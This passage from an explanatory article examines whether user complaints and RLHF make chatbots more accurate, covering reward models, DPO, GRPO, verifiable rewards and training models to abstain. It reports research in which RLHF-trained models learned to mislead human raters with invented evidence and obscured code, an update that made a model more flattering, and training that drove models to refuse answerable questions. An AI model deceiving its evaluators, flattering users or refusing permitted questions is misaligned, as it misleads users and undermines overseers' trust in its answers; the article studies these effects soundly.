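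A company using an LLM judge might miss these gains. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of a real answer without seeing the complaint, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. In cases where only the revision written with feedback resolved the issue, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model (215 cases) and 54% of the time for the small model (274 cases).

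Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a judge tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's answers, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the planted error without help, but in only 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback. Second, revisions made without feedback more often improved style, which the judge seemed to reward. In the museum example, a judge that would also give 1987 as the date could prefer a neatly formatted wrong answer to a plain one with the right date.

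An important weakness of the results on real conversations is that human checks agreed poorly with the AI's decisions about which issues had been resolved (kappa = 0.24). Kappa can be low when nearly all cases get the same label, so this figure does not show how often the AI was wrong. But the improvements from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% depend on those decisions, which also determined which cases counted as decisive. A revision that followed a mistaken complaint would count as a success, even though the judge would be right to prefer the other answer.

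The planted errors provide firmer evidence because human and AI decisions agreed much more closely there, with a kappa of 0.81. The judge picked the corrected answer in about 81% of the small model's decisive cases but in only 54.6% of the large model's, little better than chance. LLM judges clearly can miss real corrections, but the 34% figure for real conversations is much less certain.

### Does training on complaints help?

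*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had reached a less hopeful conclusion using complaints from two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. GPT-4o-mini wrote two sets of new answers to the users' requests, one based on the request and the complaint, the other on the request alone. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, using the complaints improved the score in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, using them lowered the score in all four. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 51.7 after training on new answers to WildChat requests, but only 31.8 when those answers took the complaints into account. The researchers suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following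 clear instructions.

The newer study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, partly answers these results. It also compared the two kinds of rewritten answers directly, using a reward model as the judge. When the reward model was not given the complaint, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher in only 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show how such a judge could miss a real correction. But including the complaint raised the shares to only 48% and 44%, so missing information cannot fully explain the low rates.

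The newer study also doesn't explain the drop on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not retrain any model, although they expect their findings to hold for training too. An LLM judge graded the WildBench answers, so a preference for polished style may have affected the scores. But WildBench used new questions, and a judge's failure to notice that an old answer had been corrected doesn't explain why a trained model did worse on new questions.

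The choice of complaints may also matter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half the feedback because it did not apply to everyone, while the earlier study trained on complaints without this filter. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on users' own conversations, but it measured those gains for individual users and drew on their conversation histories. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered complaints and have people check its answers to new questions.

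## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback change a model's answers?

Once a reviewer has confirmed that the museum opened in 1978, developers can use the correction in training to change the model's weights. They usually train models on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained a base model on about 10,000 example answers. It then used people's comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Finally, it used the reward model's scores to train the language model on 31,000 prompts. Developers now use far more data and repeat or reorder these stages, but most still rely on the same basic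 methods.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model may keep writing after it has answered a question. Lambert prompted one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, an assistant that Lambert helped to build from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

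The first step, supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each token in a good answer. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each one. Suppose for simplicity that the year "1978" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.3, it adds 1.20 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11.

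Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pre-training, but it makes smaller adjustments and leaves the question's tokens out of the loss, because the model needs to learn to answer questions, not write them. Someone has to supply a good answer for each example, and the example contains no bad answer for comparison. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so developers also train models on comparisons.

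### Reward models

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a question and answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

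The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs of answers.

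InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, which are far from independent because they all concern the same prompt. When OpenAI mixed these pairs freely into the data, the reward model fitted those prompts too closely, so the company averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

The trained reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, including answers to new questions. But its scores predict which answers people prefer, and people may prefer a wrong answer.

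### The objective and its solution

The language model should now earn higher scores without changing too much. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, so a language model that drifts far from them may find answers that score well but are bad. RLHF therefore maximizes

expected reward − β × D(new, old).

The expected reward is the average score of the new model's answers, and β is a number that developers choose. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

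D(new, old) = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old).

The sum runs over all possible answers, and D is zero if nothing has changed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known exact solution to this problem:

p_new = p_old × e^(r/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of p_old × e^(r/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A high reward multiplies an answer's old probability by a large number, so its new probability depends on both the reward and the old one.

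Suppose the chatbot can give only three answers to the museum question, and β is 0.5. The right year has the highest rating, "I don't know" comes second, and a wrong year has the lowest.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | e^(r/β) | Old probability × e^(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 1978 (right) | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.72 |
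| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The right year is now the most likely answer, but the model still gives the wrong one about a fifth of the time. A model that always answered 1978 would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence of 1.20 would bring a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40. The unchanged model has no divergence and a total of 0.35. The solution in the table has an expected reward of 0.76 and a divergence of 0.40, for a total of 0.56, the highest possible.

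A larger β keeps the model closer to its old answers. The answer 1987 would remain the most likely at β = 2, with a probability of 0.49 against 0.40 for 1978. At β = 0.1, the probability of 1978 would exceed 0.99.

Suppose instead that the raters don't know when the museum opened and prefer a confident answer. They give the wrong year, 1987, a reward of 1, perhaps because it came with a vivid story about the opening. They give 1978 a reward of 0.5 and "I don't know" a reward of 0. The new probabilities are then about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. The algorithm and β are the same as before, but training has made the wrong answer more common and "I don't know" rare, because the formula uses the raters' preferences and has no term for truth.

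The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the model had given 1978 a probability of 0.001 and 1987 a probability of 0.899, the accurate ratings would raise 1978 to just 0.006 and "I don't know" from 0.1 to 0.23.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

A real chatbot can write so many different answers that nobody can calculate Z. Reinforcement learning instead works toward the solution by trying out answers:

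1. The model writes ten answers to the museum question. In a typical group, six give 1987, three give 1978 and one is "I don't know".
2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the average is 0.35.
3. Software subtracts the average from each score. The result, called the advantage, is −0.35 for 1987, 0.65 for 1978 and 0.15 for "I don't know".
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.
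5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats over thousands of batches of questions.

At first, "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. Once the model gives the right year often enough to push the average score above 0.5, "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less likely.

The model also has to produce an answer before training can reward it. If 1978 had a probability of 0.001, it would appear in only about 1% of groups of ten answers. If all ten answers gave 1987, every advantage would be zero and the scores would not change the model.

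Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that made RLHF popular, estimates the advantage with an additional large model, called the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the weights. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond a set range. With a limit of 20%, for example, a rewarded token that started with a probability of 0.3 would get no further push from that batch after passing 0.36.

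Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps this limit but saves memory by doing without a value model. It compares several answers to the same question, as in the steps above, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the museum example the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages become −0.78 for 1987, 1.44 for 1978 and 0.33 for "I don't know". When nearly all the answers to a question get the same score, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the few exceptions a large effect on training. This can help if only one answer in ten succeeds, but it also gives a single mistaken score more influence.

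Both algorithms can include the divergence penalty, although developers training models to reason through problems often leave it out.

### Training directly on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor newly written answers. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

r = β ln(p_new / p_old) + β ln Z.

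In a comparison of two answers to the same question, β ln Z is the same for both and cancels out. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−ln σ(β ln(p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred)) − β ln(p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected))).

The language model can now learn from stored pairs much as a reward model does. For the probabilities in the first museum table, the expression inside σ is 1, which is the difference between the rewards for 1978 and 1987. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly cause larger adjustments. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent.

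A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose one trained model gives 1978 a probability of 0.6 and 1987 a probability of 0.3, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.1. Since the original probabilities were 0.3 and 0.6, both models have the same loss, 0.41. But the second model gives some other answer 70% of the time, perhaps a third year that nobody rated. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both answers and lowers the rejected one more.

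In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding a dialogue. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in later comparisons. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model on stored answers, often written by other models, rather than on answers it generates during training. Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice of algorithm.

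A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it doesn't produce the pair of answers that DPO needs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains on such yes-or-no labels. The method is named after two psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It measures how much more likely an answer has become during training, compares this with an estimate of how far the model has changed overall, and pushes good answers above that level and bad ones below it. Developers can give good and bad answers different weights.

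On models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO, even when the researchers made its data by splitting DPO's pairs into single answers. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which is useful if an app receives many more complaints than compliments. But these experiments used existing research data, and KTO provides no way to determine what a chatbot's user meant by a thumbs-down.

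| Method | Training data | Other models it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | New answers with scores | A source of scores, such as a reward model; a value model; usually a frozen copy of the starting model |
| GRPO | Several new answers to each question, with scores | A source of scores; often a frozen copy of the starting model |
| DPO | Stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers | A frozen copy of the starting model |
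| KTO | Stored single answers labeled good or bad | A frozen copy of the starting model |

### Combining several rewards

One reward model can't capture everything companies want from an answer. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its rules for model behavior and whether users like them. It uses several reward signals, which may come from reward models or from automatic checks against known answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model.

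A weighted sum is a simple way to combine signals, such as the two sets of museum rewards from before. One set measures correctness and gives 0 for 1987, 1 for 1978 and 0.5 for "I don't know". The other measures approval and gives the same answers 1, 0.5 and 0. With β still at 0.5, the new probabilities depend on the weights as follows.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on approval | 1987 | 1978 | "I don't know" |
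|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With equal weights, 1978 has the highest combined reward, at 0.75 compared with 0.5 for 1987. The wrong year, 1987, is still the most likely answer because it was twice as likely as 1978 before training. The two years become equally likely when correctness has a weight of about 56%.

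Adding a reward signal can change a model's behavior even if the existing signals stay the same. In OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more flattering, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that together weakened the influence of the main reward signal. A signal that runs from 0 to 10 can also outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1, so developers often rescale scores before using them.

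Some developers now train separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics or programming, and then train one model to combine their skills, rather than putting every goal into a single training run. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. Developers still have to decide how much each skill should count in the final model.

### What a score leaves out

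Suppose a chatbot writes 200 words about a museum and gets only the opening year wrong. A user who replies, "It was 1978, not 1987," identifies the mistake and supplies the right answer, while a low score for the whole text does neither. Even learning that 1987 was wrong would leave 99 possible years if 100 had seemed equally plausible.

RLHF normally gives one score to a complete answer, and GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in it. If an answer about a museum describes its architect correctly but gives a wrong year, a low score makes both the correct sentences and the wrong year less likely. Much of this evens out over many samples, because sentences that appear equally often in good and bad answers become more likely about as often as they become less likely, while the wrong year appears mainly in answers with low scores. PPO's value model can divide the credit more finely,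 but it also has to learn from scores for whole answers.

Some reward models score each step of a solution, and researchers have experimented with ratings of individual tokens and with written comments. Lambert describes this more detailed feedback as richer but more complicated to collect.

If a company uses the written correction only to label the original answer as bad, the model isn't given the right year, 1978, and has to come up with it by chance. Turning the correction into an example answer avoids this problem.

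### Why an update affects other questions

The same weights produce the answers to every question, so an adjustment that makes 1978 a more likely answer to the question about the museum also slightly changes other answers. No setting limits the change to the question a user complained about.

The reward model also extends raters' preferences to new subjects. If raters often favor confident answers over "I don't know", it may learn to score confident answers highly on any subject. Reinforcement learning will then favor confident answers about medicines or tax rules, even if no rater saw a question on those subjects.

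OpenAI measured one example when it investigated its models' use of the word "goblin". The reward for its "Nerdy" personality applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. As these words became more common under the Nerdy instructions, their use rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit grew stronger because some of the model's own answers were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

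Developers also depend on this spread because they can't collect ratings for every question. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow a route through city streets using compass directions such as north and east, then tested them with "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%, because the model had memorized the compass directions and lost an ability it already had.

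Reinforcement learning also tends to damage older skills less. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), whose results Lambert summarizes, found that models forgot more when their answers on a new task diverged further from the original model's, and that this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning usually stayed closer to the original model because it trained on answers the model already had some chance of writing.

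A model can still pick up an unwanted habit when its divergence is low. If it uses a rare word twice as often as before, its divergence barely increases, but users may keep noticing the word.

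## Does this training make models more accurate?

Training can stop the chatbot from answering 1987 by drawing out knowledge it already has, teaching it to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong, or adding new knowledge. The chatbot already gives the correct year, 1978, three times in ten, and training can make that its usual answer. If the correct year were missing from its weights, the chatbot would need new knowledge to give it.

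RLHF is best at getting a model to use knowledge it already has, if the reward favors right answers over wrong ones. It can also teach a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, though models easily learn to decline too often. It adds few new facts, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model already produces.

### Early results

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported clear gains in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it came from. On tasks that had to use only a supplied text, such as summaries, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Neither gain required new facts, because a model can reject a myth if its training data already included the correction, and it can keep to a text in its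 context window.

Raters can reward accuracy only if they can recognize it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when errors are hard to spot. They used PPO to train two models of about 7 billion weights each, one to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and the other to write Python programs.

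For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on public votes on chatbots' answers, and a specialized one, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments for the programming task, so they simulated a hurried rater. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

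For each task, people then judged answers to 250 questions, some given before training and some after, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
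|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved. Raters did worse than chance at judging answers produced after training with the specialized reward model. The reading model learned to defend wrong choices with invented or selective evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

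The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read, so the time limit forced raters to rely heavily on the model's argument. A rater with the museum's own records open would be much harder to mislead about its opening date. The experiment shows what RLHF can do when people cannot check an answer properly, as is the case for many real users.

### Rewards from checked answers

Developers can avoid this problem by using a verifiable reward, which is based on a check instead of someone's opinion. Software compares the model's mathematical results with known solutions, runs tests on its programs, and compares its factual answers with a reference. The rest of the training, including the GRPO algorithm, can stay the same.

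The check still has to be thorough. Wen and colleagues also used an automatic check to reward code, but it ran only two easy tests, so it rewarded many faulty programs.

Training can make a model more accurate when its answers are checked reliably. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. On questions held back from training, the share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%.

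The model trained only on general questions, but its accuracy on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, rose from 55.8% to 66.0%. The general questions could not have taught it many biomedical facts, so it must already have had much of the knowledge it used.

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers to NaturalQuestions did far less. Accuracy reached only 40.0% on the held-back questions and fell to 53.4% on BioASQ. Learning from an example when one museum opened doesn't help a model answer the same question about another museum. The fine-tuned model also gave more wrong answers than before on all four question sets. It had stopped abstaining, probably because every training example contained an answer.

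Reinforcement learning also made a model more accurate but more likely to mislead its users. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was more cautious than Llama, answered 23.0% of the NaturalQuestions correctly, got 44.5% wrong and abstained on 32.5%. After training with the reward of 1 or 0, it answered 37.0% correctly, got 63.0% wrong and never abstained.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explained this result in a 2025 paper, which OpenAI summarized in *Why language models hallucinate*. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the pre-training text. An arbitrary fact, such as a small museum's opening date, follows no such pattern, and nothing in the text labels statements as true or false. Later training and testing reward lucky guesses, so models learn to guess.

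Suppose the chatbot is 40% confident that the museum opened in 1978. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, answering earns 0.4 points on average. Even at 1% confidence, guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. A test or training program picks a confidence threshold, t, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's confidence is c, the average value of answering is

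c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when c is greater than t. The table applies the formula to the chatbot's 40% confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average value of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 40% | 2/3 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | Abstain |
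| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | Abstain |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A quiz app might accept guesses at 25% confidence, while a chatbot that gives drug doses should require much higher confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust its threshold.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If the model assigns its answers a 40% chance of being right but only 20% are, it will answer at a threshold of 25% and lose an average of 0.07 points per question.

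### Training models to say "I don't know"

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty of this kind to reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% for every question.

Gao and colleagues compared TruthRL's reward with their own method, KARL, using the same Llama model. The table gives percentages of all questions.

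| Training | NaturalQuestions: right | Abstained | Wrong | BioASQ: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructed to abstain if unsure) | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 0.3 | 43.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 9.5 |

TruthRL's reward sharply reduced wrong answers, but the model also stopped answering many questions it could have answered correctly. On BioASQ, its share of correct answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. The cautious Qwen model abstained even more often, on 83.0% of the questions in NaturalQuestions.

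Gao and colleagues blame what they call the abstention trap. Early in training, many of GRPO's groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so "I don't know" scores above average in those groups. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the model learns nothing more from that group.

If at least one answer in the group is right, KARL treats the question as answerable and takes away a point for either abstaining or answering wrongly. If none is right, abstaining earns a point. In the museum example, three of the ten answers give the right year, 1978, so training would push the chatbot to answer. KARL also begins with a stage in which only right answers earn a reward on some questions, so the model practices answering before it learns when to abstain.

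The best method depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On NaturalQuestions, rewarding only right answers scores highest if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. KARL scores highest from there up to 1.5 points, and TruthRL's reward scores highest above that. KARL's range corresponds to a threshold t of about 33% to 60%. On BioASQ the range is wider, from about 25% to 77%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid errors could still prefer the more cautious model.

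Fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain, but the model may then abstain on questions it could previously answer. The R-Tuning method relabels questions a model is unsure about with "I don't know" and trains the model on them. After this training, Llama abstained on 87.8% of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

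**Adjusting for difficulty.** Pan and colleagues keep TruthRL's reward but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of an abstention, where p is the share of the model's attempts at the question that are correct. The adjustment to "I don't know" therefore ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The benefit was small. Their method detected when to abstain better than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, which could easily happen by chance. They ran each training setup only once, and their LLM judge had agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time in an earlier check.

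Some questions are unanswerable because they leave out necessary information. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. The paper describes training a model of 3 billion weights, which earned 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" to such questions and another 0.7 if it correctly identified the missing information. It lost a point if it abstained on a question it could have answered. The model became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at handling unanswerable questions. This kind of abstention may be easier to learn than abstaining when the model doesn't know a fact, such as a date in a question about a museum, because the missing information can be detected from the question alone.

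### When a model stops answering altogether

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, penalizing errors drives a model toward refusing every question, including those it can answer.

In one simulation, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 20% chance with a hard one. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, so answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5, or 0.45 points, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5, or −3.4. The best strategy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.225 points per question over the whole set. Answering everything averages about −1.5, and abstaining on everything averages 0.

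The same weights affect how likely the model is to answer both hard and easy questions, so the large losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, its average score rises toward zero, so training seems to be going well to a developer who watches only that score.

Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it is hard to train it to start again. If P is the probability that it answers, every adjustment to its tendency to answer contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. A small factor weakens both the effect of the reward for answering easy questions and the divergence penalty's pull toward the model's earlier behavior.

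Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in real models, using a mix of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. They followed 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In three matching runs where the hard questions didn't count toward the reward, the model kept answering.

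The larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. It gave almost no answers for about 6,000 more steps, then partly recovered. This was a single run, so it does not show how often a larger model would recover.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the intended penalty for wrong answers. Take a group with nine abstentions, which score 0, and one wrong answer, which scores −k. The average score is −0.1k and the standard deviation is 0.3k, so the wrong answer's advantage is −0.9k/0.3k, or −3, whatever the size of k. A single right answer among nine abstentions gets an advantage of +3. Because the two advantages are equal in size, the confidence threshold for answering is back at 50%, even if the developer wanted 90%.

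These findings fit Gao and colleagues' results. On NaturalQuestions, both their models began with more wrong answers than right ones, so answering everything would have lost points under TruthRL's reward. Neither model stopped answering completely. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so GRPO's division does not change its threshold. Other successful experiments may have avoided the collapse because their training questions were easier for the model.

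Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and a separate output reports its confidence, c. The confidence earns

1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chatbot is right about museums 40% of the time, reporting 40% earns an average of 0.76, while reporting 90% earns 0.51. The model also needs a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

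After training, software replaces any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold with "I don't know". A developer can later change the threshold without retraining the model. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, this method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The evidence comes from one family of small models answering short factual questions. A component that reads the model's internal state estimated the confidence, so it is unclear whether the method would work for confidence that a chatbot expresses in words.

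### How accurate are current models?

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many fields, uses the same scoring as TruthRL: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models in its 2025 results scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. The test concentrates on hard questions, so these scores do not mean that most of the models' everyday answers were wrong. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

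OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. This is the most direct public measure of whether reported mistakes persist in later versions. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company takes ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged, removes identifying details and has the new model respond. It then measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. For the museum conversation, the second measure would show whether the new model still gives 1987.

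OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) give figures for tests on flagged conversations, but the system card's text describes the results only in words.

| New model | Earlier model | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Each claim 33% less likely to be false; each response 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
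| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; significantly less likely to repeat the reported one |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | Substantially fewer errors; less likely to repeat the reported one |

The two figures for GPT-5.4 differ because a response counts as containing an error even if only one of its claims is false. Suppose every response makes ten claims and each has a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. About 80% of responses then contain an error. Cutting that chance by a third, to 10%, lowers the share of responses with an error to 65%, a relative fall of only 19%.

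GPT-5.5 Instant improved more on another of OpenAI's tests than on flagged conversations, making 52.5% fewer false claims on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. This may be because flagged conversations are harder. OpenAI says they are especially prone to errors and that error rates in normal use should be much lower.

Absolute error rates are harder to find. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later that day and then changed them back. The figures probably come from the test on flagged conversations, the only test in the system card's section on hallucinations, but Forlini does not say so.

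Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's with the original figures and about a fifth with the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most of its test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version and settings, which is a wide margin for a rate as low as 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also criticized the system card for not giving the number of questions in the hallucination test.

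A test built from old mistakes can also overstate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. On a test that contains only the first model's mistakes, the second would look far more accurate. OpenAI does not say which earlier models the flagged answers came from, so it is hard to tell how much this affects the comparisons.

A model's error rate can fall without the model learning the right answers. Asked about the museum, a new model could say "I don't know", which would avoid any error, or answer 1968, which would avoid the reported error but still be wrong. OpenAI could separate these cases by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as Gao and colleagues did.

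The results also cannot show how much users' reports contributed. A new model may do better because of a stronger base model, more time to reason or better use of search. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search the web. That could correct the museum's date even if 1987 were still the model's most likely answer without a search. To measure the effect of the reports, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the corrections and one without, and compare them on flagged errors that neither had seen in training.

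## What goes wrong when users' approval is the reward?

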